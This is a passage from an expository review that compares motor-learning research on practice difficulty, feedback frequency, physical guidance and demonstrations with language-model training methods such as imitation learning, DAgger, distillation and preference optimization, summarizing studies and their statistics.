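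Each result is a standardized mean difference, the gap between the two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation of the scores. A positive number means the random-practice group did better. A difference of 0.55 means the average person in the random group did better than about 71% of the blocked group, if scores follow a normal distribution. "Applied" studies took place in settings such as sports lessons and surgical training.

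| | Retention | Transfer |
|---|---|---|
| Studies | 54 | 34 |
| Participants | 2,068 | 1,421 |
| Overall difference | 0.63 | 0.55 |
| Overall, without outliers | 0.43 | 0.40 |
| Laboratory studies | 0.92 | 0.75 |
| Applied studies | 0.23 | 0.34 |
| Applied studies, without outliers | −0.01 | 0.11 |

(The results section of the transfer review gives 0.37 for applied studies, but 0.34 matches its abstract and the middle of its confidence interval.)

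Random practice clearly helped in the laboratory. In applied studies, neither the retention nor the transfer difference was statistically significant, and both nearly disappeared when a few extreme results were removed. The evidence that the two settings differ is stronger for retention (p = 0.03) than for transfer (p = 0.25). A 2023 review of sports practice by Ammar and colleagues also found a small, non-significant transfer benefit of 0.24 and called the effect a myth. Czyż and colleagues criticize that review for missing important databases, but their own applied results are fairly similar.

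Age may explain part of the contrast. In the retention review, the difference was 0.02 for people under 18, 0.63 for adults and 1.45 for people over 60. However, all the studies of older adults took place in laboratories and all but one of the studies of under-18s in applied settings, so it is unclear from these data whether age or setting mattered more.

The complexity of the task is another possible reason. Pressing keys in a sequence is easy, so learners can cope with the extra effort of mixing several sequences. A golf swing or volleyball serve may already take all of a beginner's attention. Mixing several such skills would then overload the beginner, who would benefit more from practice that reduces the load. If so, learners need more load when practising simple skills and less when practising complex ones, and results from simple laboratory tasks are a poor guide to teaching complex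 skills. Czyż and colleagues consider this explanation plausible. It also fits the challenge point framework, but only as an explanation made after the results were known.

Results varied widely around these averages. The reviewers estimated that 90% of the variation among retention results and 86% among transfer results reflected real differences between studies or outcomes, rather than chance differences in who took part. For transfer, the estimated standard deviation of the true effects is about 0.94. If the effects follow a normal distribution around the average of 0.55, about 28% of them favour blocked practice. The average is therefore a weak basis for predicting the effect for one skill and one group of learners.

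The averages may also be too high. Only three of the retention studies and two of the transfer studies were rated moderate quality or better. Some papers left out non-significant results, and the reviewers could not always obtain the numbers. Both reviews excluded dissertations and conference papers, where null results may be more common. The reviewers did not run the usual statistical tests for publication bias because they considered them unreliable when results varied so much, so the size of any bias is unknown.

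### How people respond to small and large errors

Harder tasks usually produce larger errors, so another way to study difficulty is to measure how much people learn from errors of different sizes. In a typical experiment, a participant reaches for a target without seeing their hand and watches a cursor instead. The computer rotates the cursor's path by some angle, and researchers measure how much the participant corrects for it on the next reach.

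The standard model of this process is

$$z_{n+1} = A z_n + B e_n,$$

where z is the person's current estimate of the disturbance, e is the error, A is the share of the estimate that survives to the next trial, and B is the learning rate. With a constant B, an error twice as large produces a correction twice as large.

*Sensitivity to prediction error in reach adaptation* (2012) found that people corrected a smaller share of large errors than of small ones. Wei and Körding had proposed an explanation in 2009. They suggested that a small miss probably comes from the person's own movement, so correcting it makes sense. A large miss is more likely to have an outside cause, so the motor system gives it less weight.

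Part of the decline may come from how researchers measured it. *The Binding of Learning to Action in Motor Adaptation* points out that earlier studies measured adaptation along the direction people had planned to move, but learning attaches to the movement they actually made. Larger errors put these two directions further apart, so the measurement misses more of the learning.

Errors normally shrink as people learn. Kim, Morehead and colleagues (2018) avoided this problem in *Invariant errors reveal limitations in motor correction* by using a cursor that always travelled at a fixed angle from the target, whichever way the hand moved. They told participants to ignore the cursor and reach straight for the target, but participants' reaches still drifted away from the cursor.

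Ninety-six people took part in eight groups, with angles from 0° to 45°. The early rate of correction grew with the error up to about 4.4° and then levelled off. This suggests another reading of the earlier findings, because a person can correct a smaller share of a larger error while learning just as much from it. For example, if every large error produces a correction of 1°, the person corrects 10% of a 10° error but only 2% of a 50° error.

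A second experiment with 30 people ran for four times as many cycles of reaches. Groups with errors of 1.75°, 3.5° and 15° adapted at clearly different speeds, but all eventually shifted their reaches by about 25°.

In *Perceptual error based on Bayesian cue combination drives implicit motor adaptation*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested 84 people with a wider range of angles, from 2° to 95°. Adaptation rose, levelled off and then fell as the angle increased, and it was significantly smaller at 64° and 95° than at 8°.

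Their explanation is that people see large errors less precisely. Participants look at the target, so a cursor that misses by a wide angle is far from the centre of their vision. In a separate experiment with 18 people, uncertainty about the cursor's direction grew from 3.2° when the cursor was 4° off to 22.6° when it was 64° off. The brain then estimates where the hand went by averaging what it sees, what it feels and what it expected, giving more weight to the more precise sources. The weight on vision is

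$$w_v = \frac{1/\sigma_v^2}{1/\sigma_v^2 + 1/\sigma_p^2 + 1/\sigma_u^2},$$

where σ_v, σ_p and σ_u are the uncertainties of sight, of the felt position of the arm and of the expected movement. The person corrects for the difference between the *perceived* direction of the hand and the target. The table applies the formula, with the researchers' estimates of the uncertainties, to a first trial in which the hand goes straight to the target.

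| Angle of the cursor | Weight on vision | Perceived error |
|---|---|---|
| 4° | 69% | 2.8° |
| 8° | 53% | 4.2° |
| 16° | 31% | 5.0° |
| 32° | 13% | 4.3° |
| 64° | 4% | 2.8° |

A 64° error therefore has about the same effect as a 4° one. This model explained 97.5% of the variation in the adaptation data, compared with 71.1% for a model based on inferring the cause of the error. But the mechanism depends on people keeping their eyes on the target, so it may not apply when they look directly at a large error.

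The cause of an error does matter in other conditions. Kim, Chua and Hu (2025), in *Causal inference, prediction and state estimation in sensorimotor learning*, rotated the cursor by 2° or 4° on random trials for 16 people. On the next reach, participants corrected about 60% of the error caused by the rotation but only about 2% of the error from their own random variation, although the two were similar in size. Correcting random errors would only make later movements less steady.

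In the new model, a larger error makes an outside disturbance seem more likely, so the person corrects more. Wei and Körding had used nearly the opposite reasoning. The new model predicted these data better than three rivals, including the one based on visual uncertainty, but the experiment used only small rotations. Researchers therefore agree that corrections do not keep growing in proportion to the error, but they disagree about why.

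These limits apply to *implicit* learning, which happens without intention, but people can also deliberately aim to one side. In *Perceptual prediction error supports implicit process in motor learning*, Zhang, Wu and Wei (2026) gave four groups of 15 people rotations of 15°, 30°, 60° or 90°. Implicit learning was smaller at 90° than at 15° or 30°, but people compensated for larger rotations by aiming further away from the target, so their total correction still increased. In all these reaching experiments, people were recalibrating a movement they could already make, whereas the participants who balanced the pole had to learn a new skill.

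## Motor-learning experiments on guidance and its withdrawal

A coach can make practice easier by giving help, or harder by taking it away, without changing the task. This help, called *guidance*, includes telling learners how far they missed, moving their arm for them and showing them someone else's attempt. *Fading* means reducing guidance step by step. Most people eventually have to perform without help, so experimenters usually remove it for the retention and transfer tests.

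### The guidance hypothesis

For much of the twentieth century, researchers assumed that people learned more when they got more feedback. *An Evaluation of the Autonomy Support Predictions and Recommendations in OPTIMAL Theory* (McKay, 2020) describes a 1961 review that treated it as established that people improve with feedback on their results, don't improve without it, and get worse when it stops. But most of the evidence came from practice sessions, where the learners were still getting feedback.

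Salmoni, Schmidt and Walter reviewed this work in 1984 and proposed what became known as the guidance hypothesis. It holds that constant feedback keeps learners close to the target during practice, but they come to rely on it. People who practise with less feedback should therefore do worse during practice and better later, when nobody gets feedback. Researchers call this switch a *reversal effect*.

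*More Feedback Is Better than Less* (Fujii, Lulic and Chen, 2016) sets out the hypothesis's three assumptions. The first is that learners who get feedback after every attempt neglect what they can see and feel for themselves. The second is that attempts without feedback make them use that information. The third is that constant feedback encourages people to correct errors too small to be worth correcting, which makes their movements less steady.

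A small calculation shows how the last of these could happen. Suppose a golfer already aims perfectly, and her putts miss only because of random variation with variance σ². After each putt, someone tells her how far she missed, and she shifts her aim by the same amount in the opposite direction. Her next miss is the previous random error, reversed, plus a new one, so the variance of her putts is 2σ², twice what it would be if she ignored the feedback.

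### Reduced, delayed and faded feedback

Some early support for the hypothesis came from flawed experiments. *Optimizing Feedback Utilization in Motor Skill Training* (Schmidt and Shapiro, 1988) describes two studies in which everyone received feedback ten times, either after every attempt or after one attempt in ten. The people with less frequent feedback did better on a later test, but they had also practised ten times as much.

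Schmidt and Shapiro corrected this in an experiment with 48 students, who tried to move a slide along a track, reversing direction twice, in exactly 550 milliseconds. Two groups made 102 attempts each, one with feedback every time and the other with feedback every third time. The group with less feedback improved more slowly during practice. Two days later it was slightly more accurate, but the difference was far from statistically significant.

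Delaying the feedback had a clearer effect. In a second experiment, 72 students made 140 attempts at a one-second version of the movement. Some saw their times on a graph after every attempt and others after every 5, 10 or 15 attempts, so they all received the same information but at different times. During practice, the average time of students who saw each result immediately was 22 milliseconds off the target, compared with 52 milliseconds for those who waited for 15 results.

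Ten minutes after practice, the groups did about equally well. Two days later the order had reversed, with errors of about 51 milliseconds in the group that got immediate feedback and 26 in the group that waited longest. One sentence in Schmidt and Shapiro's report swaps these two figures, but the report's description of the trend and its discussion both fit the order given here. Schmidt and Shapiro suggest that students who had to wait learned to judge their own errors, while the others drifted off target without noticing.

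The experiment gave little evidence that constant feedback makes movements unsteady. Students who saw every result immediately varied slightly more from one attempt to the next during practice, but the difference was not significant.

In the classic experiments on fading, by Winstein and Schmidt (1990), participants practised moving a lever in a prescribed pattern. The first experiment found no clear advantage for less frequent feedback. Winstein and Schmidt then compared feedback after every attempt with feedback after half the attempts, given often at the start of practice and rarely at the end. The faded-feedback group did better on a delayed test without feedback. *Does Frequent Augmented Feedback Really Degrade Learning?*, by Marschall, Bund and Wiemeyer, lists the study with 58 participants and an effect of 0.67 standard deviations in favour of reduced feedback.

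This comparison changes two things at once, because the fading group also got half as much feedback. Testing whether fading itself helps requires comparing it with the same amount of feedback spread evenly over practice. Chen's *High Contextual Interference and Reduced Frequency of Knowledge of Results (KR)* made this comparison on a task where people had to anticipate the right moment to respond. Evenly spread feedback after 30% of attempts produced the best retention and transfer.

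Another way to reduce feedback is to give it only when the learner's miss exceeds a set tolerance. If the tolerance stays fixed, the learner gets less feedback as they improve. Marschall and colleagues describe a 1995 golf-putting experiment by Goodwin and Meeuwsen that tested this method over 100 practice putts. One group got feedback after every putt, and another only when the miss exceeded 10% of the distance to the target. For a third group the tolerance shrank from 20% to 5%, and for a fourth it grew from 0% to 20%.

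Learners who received feedback after every putt did best during practice, but those with a fixed tolerance of 10% did best on both the immediate and the later test. They even outperformed learners with a growing tolerance, which was designed to withdraw feedback over time. However, the fixed-tolerance learners still got information when they received no feedback, since they knew that silence meant the putt had been close enough.

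Schmidt and Bjork (1992), in *New Conceptualizations of Practice*, describe similar evidence from memory research. People saw each name on a list once and then tried to recall it three times. When the three tests followed immediately, they recalled about 95% of the names during practice but only 33% half an hour later. With four or five other items before each test, they recalled 43% during practice and 41% later. Later recall was highest, at 48%, when the first interval was short and each subsequent one was longer. Lengthening the intervals resembles fading because the task starts easy and becomes harder, but it doesn't involve withdrawing feedback.

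### What the studies show when pooled

Reviews of the literature support the guidance hypothesis much less than the best-known experiments do. Marschall and colleagues pooled 40 studies and found only a weak reversal effect overall. It appeared with laboratory tasks, long practice, and tasks in which people adjusted the speed or force of a movement they could already make. They concluded that reduced feedback is about as good as full feedback, so a coach does not have to comment on every attempt.

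These conditions may not be reliable. According to *Reducing Knowledge of Results about Relative versus Absolute Timing*, earlier experiments suggested nearly the opposite, that less feedback helps people learn the general pattern of a movement but makes them worse at adjusting it.

McKay, Hussien and colleagues (2021) conducted a larger analysis, *Meta-analysis of reduced relative feedback frequency effect on motor learning and performance*, of 75 effects from 61 papers with 2,228 participants. Reducing feedback frequency made no significant difference during practice, shortly afterwards or on delayed tests. The results varied a good deal between studies, but none of the features the researchers examined explained the variation. They also estimated that the studies were severely underpowered, with too few participants to detect a realistic effect reliably.

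*Meta-analysis of reduced feedback frequency experiments fails to detect significant change* covers a related set of 37 studies with 1,145 participants. Reduced feedback had an advantage of 0.06 standard deviations on immediate tests and 0.21 on delayed ones. The guidance hypothesis predicts an increase between the two, but this one was not statistically significant (p = 0.47).

The 95% confidence interval for the increase, calculated from the p-value, is about −0.26 to 0.56, so the data are compatible with a substantial reversal effect, no effect, or a small effect in the other direction. The studies had 31 participants on average. If the true advantage on delayed tests is 0.21, an experiment of that size has less than a 10% chance of detecting it, and an 80% chance would require about 700 participants.

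Small studies also tend to overestimate effects. With so few participants, only a large difference reaches significance, so published effects will be too large on average if journals prefer significant results. Missing data could add to the problem. The researchers found 74 eligible articles but could calculate effects for only 37 studies, even after writing to authors and reading numbers off published graphs.

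McKay tested fading directly, in a larger experiment than most. Seventy-two people practised 50 golf putts from behind a screen that hid where the ball stopped, so they knew the result only when the experimenter told them. Half heard the result of every putt, while the others heard the results of half their putts, more often at the start than at the end. The two groups did not differ significantly during practice or on the retention and transfer tests the next day.

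Feedback still improved learning in most of the 24 randomized trials that Petancevski, Inns and colleagues reviewed in *The effect of augmented feedback on the performance and learning*. The trials covered sports and other whole-body skills and had 895 participants in total. Their results conflicted on how often to give feedback. Eighteen trials had a high risk of bias, and the other six raised some concerns about bias.

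### Why more feedback sometimes wins

Two recent experiments show how much results can differ between studies. In *Effect of Reduced Feedback Frequencies on Motor Learning* (Marco-Ahulló, Villarrasa-Sapiña and colleagues, 2024), 60 young adults practised balancing on a seesaw. A screen showed them how far they were from level during all, two thirds, one third or none of their 12 practice trials. Only the group with feedback on two thirds of the trials improved significantly, both immediately and a day later. The group with constant feedback got worse between the two tests, as the guidance hypothesis predicts.

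Marco-Ahulló and colleagues conclude that feedback on 67% of trials is best, but the groups did not differ significantly on any test. One group can improve significantly and another just miss significance even when they improve by nearly the same amount. No group improved at balancing on a seesaw that tipped sideways instead of forwards and backwards, so there was no sign of transfer.

Fujii and colleagues found the opposite with 20 blindfolded adults, who learned to reach for a target with an unusual movement, similar to a hook punch. A tone grew louder as their elbow and shoulder angles departed from the intended pattern. Half the participants heard it on all 100 practice attempts and half on every other attempt. When tested without the tone, both immediately after practice and the next day, those who had always heard it were more accurate than the others, and their movements were no less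 steady.

The kind of feedback may explain part of the disagreement. A golfer can learn to feel that a putt was too hard, so she can still judge her putts when the feedback stops. Someone learning an arbitrary combination of joint angles with their eyes covered may have little idea what the correct movement feels like until the tone has guided them through it many times. Timing alone does not explain the difference between the two results, because the balance group with constant feedback also received it during the movement and still did badly.

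Task difficulty is another possible reason. Wulf, Shea and Matschiner (1998) found that frequent feedback helped people learn slalom movements on a ski simulator, which is harder than moving a slide along a track. McKay cites two earlier experiments in which the best feedback schedule also seemed to depend on how complex or difficult the task was. This would fit the challenge point framework, since removing feedback makes practice harder.

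The best frequency of feedback can also depend on what the feedback draws attention to. In a 2002 experiment that McKay describes, less frequent feedback was better when it directed learners' attention to their own bodies, and more frequent feedback was better when it directed attention to the effect of the movement. A later experiment with children learning a soccer throw-in found the same pattern. The guidance hypothesis does not predict this, because learners could come to depend on either kind of feedback.

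### Moving the learner's body

Unlike feedback, physical guidance changes the movement itself. A golfer who hears that her putt fell short has still made the putt herself. If an instructor steers her arms, she makes a movement she might never have produced on her own, and she may not experience the errors she will have to correct when she is alone.

*Effects of physical guidance and knowledge of results on motor learning* (Winstein, Pohl and Lewthwaite, 1994) compared physical guidance with feedback on results. People practised moving to a target with one kind of help or the other, given either frequently or on a fading schedule. Frequent physical guidance led to the poorest retention. On the transfer test, frequent help of either kind led to the least accurate movements. Physical guidance therefore seems riskier than feedback when learners get help nearly all the time.

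In *Effect of Physical Guidance on Learning a Tracking Task in Children*, Nobari, Azimzadeh and colleagues (2021) tested five amounts of physical guidance with 25 boys who had cerebral palsy. The boys moved a loop around a square wire without touching it. Over eight sessions, an experimenter held each boy's hand to guide it on 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of his attempts, depending on his group. The table shows average error scores, which were about 18 in every group before training.

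| Attempts with guidance | End of training | Four days later | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 7.80 | 11.11 | 3.31 |
| 25% | 8.61 | 11.71 | 3.10 |
| 50% | 5.10 | 9.71 | 4.61 |
| 75% | 3.27 | 8.45 | 5.18 |
| 100% | 4.18 | 11.93 | 7.75 |

The boys who had constant guidance did well at the end of training, but their performance dropped the most afterwards and they finished with the highest average error. This looks like the dependence that the guidance hypothesis describes. The 75% group's performance also dropped more than that of the groups with little or no guidance, but it had learned so much more in training that it still made the fewest errors four days later. A large drop after guidance ends therefore does not prove that the guidance was a mistake.

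The best result came from an intermediate level, as the challenge point framework predicts, but each group had only five boys. The 75% group did significantly better than the 0%, 25% and 100% groups on the delayed test, but not significantly better than the 50% group. All the boys used their less affected hand, and they had a condition that can make it hard to sense and plan movements, so the best amount of guidance could be lower for other learners.

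### Letting learners decide when to have help

A robot can give physical help more precisely than a person. In *Self-Control of Haptic Assistance for Motor Learning* (Williams, Tseung and Carnahan, 2017), 45 adults traced a curve with a stylus held in their weaker hand. When assistance was on, a motor pulled the stylus back towards the curve with a force that grew with its distance from the curve. Each person in one group chose whether to have this assistance before each block of five attempts. Each person in a second group got it on the same blocks as a partner in the first group, and a third group practised without it.

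Participants who could choose asked for assistance on 36% of blocks on average, but one never asked for it and another asked for it on 11 of the 12 blocks. They did not ask for less as practice went on, averaging 2.0 assisted blocks in the first half and 2.4 in the second. How often they had assistance was related to how well they later traced the curve without it, but this was not true of their partners. This could mean that people who choose their own help use it better, or only that a person's skill affects how often they ask.

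In other experiments, learners did reduce the help they used. Williams and colleagues describe studies in which people learning to use a ski simulator or a balance platform could choose when to hold on to poles. They used the poles less and less, and later did better than partners who had been given the poles on the same schedule without a choice. *Decreasing the proportion of self control trials during the acquisition period* (Patterson, 2011) cites studies in which learners asked for feedback often at first and less often later.

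In these results, learners seem to fade guidance without being told to. But the evidence that choosing one's own schedule improves learning is weak. McKay pooled 56 experiments on choice during practice and found an average benefit of 0.43 standard deviations. The published experiments showed a strong benefit and the unpublished ones almost none. When corrected for the selective publication of significant results, the estimate fell to 0.13 and was no longer significant.

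Robots can also push the learner further from the target, which researchers call *error amplification*. This is meant to make errors easier to notice and give the learner more to correct. In the reaching experiments described earlier, people's automatic corrections stopped growing once errors reached a few degrees. This suggests that amplifying a small error might speed up the adjustment of a familiar movement, while amplifying a large one would add little.

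### Watching skilled and unskilled people

A demonstration shows the learner a movement that someone else made, without moving the learner's body. The demonstrator can be an expert far above the learner's level or another beginner, which makes demonstration the closest human parallel to training a model on responses from stronger or weaker sources.

Watching an expert shows people what a movement should look like, while watching a beginner make mistakes and try to correct them lets people practise spotting errors. *Effects of the Model's Skill Level on Observational Motor Learning* compared the two using a computer tracking game. Before playing, some people watched a skilled player, some watched a beginner who was still learning, and some watched nobody. Watching the beginner was about as useful as watching the skilled player.

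Results from other tasks vary, and some favour skilled demonstrators. Andrieux and Proteau (2016), in *Observational Learning*, report that in their laboratory's earlier experiments, people learned a new movement better after watching both an expert and a novice than after watching only one of them. They think the expert gives observers a standard to aim for and the novice gives them practice in detecting errors.

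The advantage of mixed demonstrations does not show how far above the learner a demonstrator should be. To find out, an experiment would have to compare demonstrators slightly above the learner's level with others far above it, while keeping the variety of demonstrations the same.

Andrieux and Proteau tested whether it helps observers to know the quality of a demonstration before they watch it. The task was to knock down three barriers and hit a target, taking 300 milliseconds for each of the four segments. Sixty students watched 60 attempts on video, spread evenly over five skill levels from beginner to expert, without practising the movement themselves. Half were told the skill level and exact times before each attempt, and half were told afterwards. Another 30 students read a newspaper or magazine instead of watching the videos.

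Both groups of observers reproduced the timing pattern better than the students who had been reading, and those who knew in advance how good each attempt would be did best, both ten minutes later and the next day. The observers learned despite watching many poor attempts, which suggests that they did more than copy what they saw. Andrieux and Proteau suggest that beginners are bad at judging quality for themselves, but that when they know an attempt is poor, they can look for what is wrong with it instead of imitating it.

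In a second experiment, 60 more students watched two sets of demonstrations. After the first set, those who learned the quality of the demonstrations in advance were again more accurate in total time. By the next day, after the second set, their advantage over students who always learned the quality afterwards was smaller and just short of significant (p = 0.079).

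## Where the human and machine findings correspond

People and language models often learn most from tasks of intermediate difficulty, and both can benefit from help that ends before the final test. But these patterns may have different causes in people and models, so similar results are a weak basis for applying advice from one to the other. A shared mechanism is a better basis, because researchers can also use it to predict results in untested cases.

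| People | Models | What they share |
|---|---|---|
| Functional task difficulty | Success rate | The shape of the result and part of the reason |
| Physically guided movement | Responses from another source | The mechanism, if the model learns by copying |
| Fading guidance | Moving from off-policy to on-policy data | The mechanism in imitation learning, only the shape in preference learning |
| Delayed test without help | Evaluation on new prompts without hints | The removal of help, but not the delay |

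### Difficulty and success rate

Under both the challenge point framework and the variance argument, a learner gains nothing from an attempt whose result is certain, but the two differ on hard tasks. In the framework, hard practice produces plenty of information that a beginner can't use. In GRPO with a right-or-wrong checker, a group of attempts that all fail produces none. A golfer who misses ten putts in a row, by contrast, can still see that most of them went left. The best success rate for a model may therefore differ from the best one for a person.

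*Curriculum unlearning in humans and neural networks* (2026) compares people and a neural network that learned the same task with the same practice schedules. Their learning curves and final scores were similar. Some of that similarity was built in, because the researchers chose the network's learning rate and noise to match people's average accuracy, although the same values had to fit every schedule. The network had only 32 hidden units, so the result may not extend to language models.

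### Mistakes that a copying learner never practises correcting

The strongest shared mechanism concerns recovery from mistakes. Suppose a program learns to drive by copying an expert who always stays in the middle of the lane. Its training data contain no examples of steering back from the edge of the road, so if the program drifts there, it is more likely to make another mistake.

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, analysed this problem for a task of T steps, each with a cost between 0 and 1. If a learner chooses the wrong action in a share ε of the situations the expert encounters, its expected total cost can exceed the expert's by as much as T²ε.

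The limit is lower if the learner's error rate is ε in the situations its own actions lead to. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) proved in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* that the extra cost is then at most uTε, where u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over afterwards.

With 100 steps and a 1% error rate, a learner that copies can lose up to 100² × 0.01 = 100 steps, or every step. This happens if it always makes its one mistake at the first step and never recovers. If the learner has the same error rate in the situations its own actions lead to, and each mistake loses one step, the limit is 1 × 100 × 0.01 = 1 step.

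The table compares these limits with two less extreme examples of copying. In the first, which Ross and colleagues cite, a mistake makes every later output wrong until another mistake cancels it. In the second, an invented example, the learner has a 1% chance at each step of making a mistake it never recovers from.

| Case | Steps lost out of 50 | Steps lost out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% error in its own situations, each mistake costs 1 step | at most 0.5 | at most 1 |
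| 1% error in its own situations, each mistake costs 5 steps | at most 2.5 | at most 5 |
| Copying, another mistake cancels the first | 9.4 | 28.7 |
| Copying, no recovery | 10.9 | 37.2 |
| Copying, worst case | 25 | 100 |

Doubling the task's length doubles the loss for the learner with a 1% error rate in its own situations, but multiplies the loss by three to four for the copying learner.

### Correcting the learner in its own situations

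Ross and colleagues' method for achieving the lower limit is called DAgger, short for dataset aggregation:

1. The expert performs the task, and the learner trains on the expert's actions.
2. The learner performs the task, and the expert labels each situation it reaches with the action the expert would have taken.
3. The learner trains again on all the data so far, then returns to step 2.

The expert can also take some of the actions in step 2 and hand more of them to the learner each round, which resembles fading. However, Ross and colleagues report that handing over all control after the first round often works best.

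The guarantee requires an expert who is available to label any situation and a learner that can learn those labels. The expert must also be able to recover from the learner's mistakes. If one wrong action can ruin the rest of the task, u can be as large as T and the advantage disappears. The two limits also apply the 1% error rate to different situations, and 1% may be harder to reach in the situations that the learner's own actions lead to.

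Later theory narrows the gap between copying and DAgger. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) studies learners that train with the logarithmic loss, as language models usually do, and use the same parameters at every step. If such a learner can represent the expert exactly and the expert always acts the same way in the same situation, the copying learner's shortfall relative to the expert also grows only in proportion to T. Correcting the learner in situations it reaches itself then brings no improvement without further assumptions. In the paper's tests with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, copying did not get worse as the task got longer.

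*To Distill or Decide?* (2025) found that copying an expert worked less well as tasks grew from 50 to 450 steps when the learner could not observe everything relevant. DAgger's results depended less on length. The paper suggests that copying errors build up mainly when the learner cannot represent the expert, rather than when it has too little data. A small language model that copies a much larger one may well be unable to represent it.

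### DAgger with language models

Li, Qiang and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents*, trained two Qwen3 models to fix software bugs, a task that takes many turns. A 30-billion-parameter teacher labelled every turn. It also took some turns itself, but fewer as training went on. The table shows the percentage of problems solved on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems.

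| Training | 4 billion parameters | 8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.2 | 7.7 |
| Copying the teacher's successful attempts | 22.9 | 23.4 |
| On-policy distillation | 23.4 | 26.2 |
| DAgger | 27.3 | 29.8 |

The smaller copying model drifted as the theory predicts. Its KL divergence from the teacher, measured on the model's own attempts, fell from 0.27 to 0.10 and then rose to 0.126, while DAgger's stayed near 0.10. The test had 466 problems, which gives each score a standard error of about two points. DAgger's lead over on-policy distillation is therefore less certain than its lead over no training.

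On-policy distillation also started more slowly. After 3,000 training samples, the smaller model solved 13% of a 100-problem subset with on-policy distillation and 20% with DAgger. Li and colleagues attribute this to a weak student's early attempts, which often make so little progress that the teacher has little useful to correct. This resembles the two-stage account of preference learning, in which outside data help most while the model's own responses are poor. But DAgger also used a different loss, so the comparison does not show how much the teacher's turns helped or whether reducing them mattered.

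Evidence is mixed on whether teachers can recover from a student's mistakes. *Capable Teacher, Myopic Scorer* (2026) let a teacher take over late in a task, at points where it disagreed most with an untrained student. From those points, the teacher did better than the student in every environment. However, *Understanding Off- vs On-Policy Distillation* (2026) cites evidence that teachers are less able to reach a correct answer when they continue from a longer opening written by the student.

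### How people learn to detect their own errors

The guidance hypothesis similarly holds that constant help keeps people from learning to detect their own errors. The closest human parallel to copying is physical guidance, which keeps the learner on the correct path.

Williams, Tremblay and Carnahan (2016), in *It Pays to Go Off-Track*, had 27 adults trace a curve 100 times with a stylus. When the stylus strayed, a motor pulled it back towards the curve for one group, pushed it further away for a second, and applied no force for a third.

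| Group | Average error in practice | Average time per tracing |
|---|---|---|
| Pulled towards the curve | 0.82 mm | 9.6 s |
| Pushed away from the curve | 2.03 mm | 15.3 s |
| No force | 0.85 mm | 16.4 s |

About a day later, everyone traced the curve without force. The group that the motor had helped was less accurate than the group it had pushed away, but neither differed significantly from the group that had trained without force. On a measure that combined speed and accuracy, none of the groups differed significantly.

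People who practised without any force made errors as small as those of the helped group, but took much longer. They were probably correcting themselves as they went, while the motor did this for the helped group. If so, whether people correct their own errors may matter more than how many they make.

Feedback after a movement is different because it leaves the movement to the learner. DAgger also gives the learner feedback on every step and never reduces it, even though the expert gives up control of the actions. It therefore provides no support for giving people less feedback.

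Experiments on error estimation suggest that frequent feedback need not harm people's learning either. *Estimation of Error Followed by Knowledge of Results* describes a 2001 experiment by Guadagnoli and Kohl in which people learned to produce a set amount of force. Some got feedback after every attempt and others after 20% of attempts, and half of each group estimated their own error after each attempt. Feedback after every attempt led to the best retention when people estimated their errors and the worst when they did not. In the paper's own experiment with 52 students, estimating errors improved learning whether feedback came after every attempt or every second one.

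In *Examining the impact of error estimation on the effects of self-controlled feedback* (Barros, Yantha and colleagues, 2019), 60 blindfolded people threw beanbags at a target. Those who estimated where each throw had landed did best the next day. A second experiment found a similar but non-significant pattern. Constant feedback may therefore be harmful mainly when it replaces people's own judgement.

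The human and machine mechanisms are only partly the same. A policy that copies an expert has no data on its own mistakes, whereas people who get constant feedback can feel their own mistakes but may ignore them. People can also learn to detect errors by watching someone else. In *Error detection processes during observational learning*, people watched a demonstrator perform a timing task and heard the result of either every attempt or every second one. Those who heard fewer results became better at detecting errors in both the demonstrator's movements and their own.

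### How preference learning differs from copying

The theory of compounding errors is about copying, but DPO learns from the contrast between two responses. Suppose a model makes a mistake in the third line of a proof, and a developer pairs this proof with a correct one from another model. DPO makes the faulty proof less likely and the correct one more likely. But the pair does not show the model how to continue after the mistake. A chosen response that contained the mistake and then corrected it would.

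On-policy pairs can show recovery from a mistake, but only if the model sometimes recovers by itself, so they do not guarantee the practice in recovering that DAgger provides. The experiments comparing a model's own pairs with outside pairs measured the quality of final answers and did not test recovery separately.

The comparison with fading is also weaker for preference learning. In DAgger, or in training with hints, the learner acts with help and later has to act without it. When a developer trains a model with DPO on outside responses and then on the model's own responses, the model never had the outside responses in front of it while writing, so the change in data does not withdraw any help.

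### Differences between people and models

People who practise unaided always make their own movements, so their practice is on-policy by default. Most studies of practice schedules therefore provide little evidence about large likelihood distances, which can arise when a developer trains a model on text it would almost never write. Demonstrations are a closer parallel to this training, but watching a movement does not directly raise the probability of making it, whereas supervised training on a response directly raises the probability of producing that response.

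Motivation and fatigue also affect how people practise. Williams and colleagues describe a golf-putting study in which amplifying people's errors made no difference to their later performance but lowered their motivation. A coach might avoid this method for that reason alone, but a developer does not have to worry about discouraging a model.

The delay in a retention test has no direct equivalent for models either. Testing an old skill after training on a new one comes closest, but it measures interference from new learning rather than the effect of time.

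Removing help before the test applies to machine learners as well as human ones. In *AutoScaffold* (2026), a teacher model adds help to the student's training prompts, but the researchers test the student without it. *Learning to Hint for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) accounts for unaided performance during training by rewarding a hint-writing model more for hints whose benefits are likely to carry over to problems without hints.

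The two fields also measure difficulty and learning on different scales. Motor-learning researchers use millimetres, milliseconds and standard deviations, while machine-learning researchers use success rates and log-probabilities. So the finding that the boys learned best with physical guidance on 75% of their attempts is no reason to take 75% of a model's preference data from outside the model.

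### Machine-learning uses of the zone of proximal development

The psychologist Lev Vygotsky used the term *zone of proximal development* for tasks that a learner cannot yet do alone but can do with help. To test whether this zone matters, researchers would have to measure success with and without help, then compare training on tasks inside and outside the zone.

Lee, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Zone of Proximal Policy Optimization*, say their method "borrows its name" from Vygotsky. When a student model answers a question correctly less than half the time, the method adds a correct teacher answer and an incorrect student answer to the prompt, without marking which is correct. The student then trains on its own new attempts.

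The method raised the average score of a 0.8-billion-parameter student from 41.0 to 50.3 on 16 tests with images. GRPO with the same repetition of hard questions reached 45.5, and on-policy distillation reached 42.3. This is good evidence for putting a teacher's answers in the prompt, but little evidence about the zone, because the method selects questions by the student's unaided success and can include some that the student would fail even with help.

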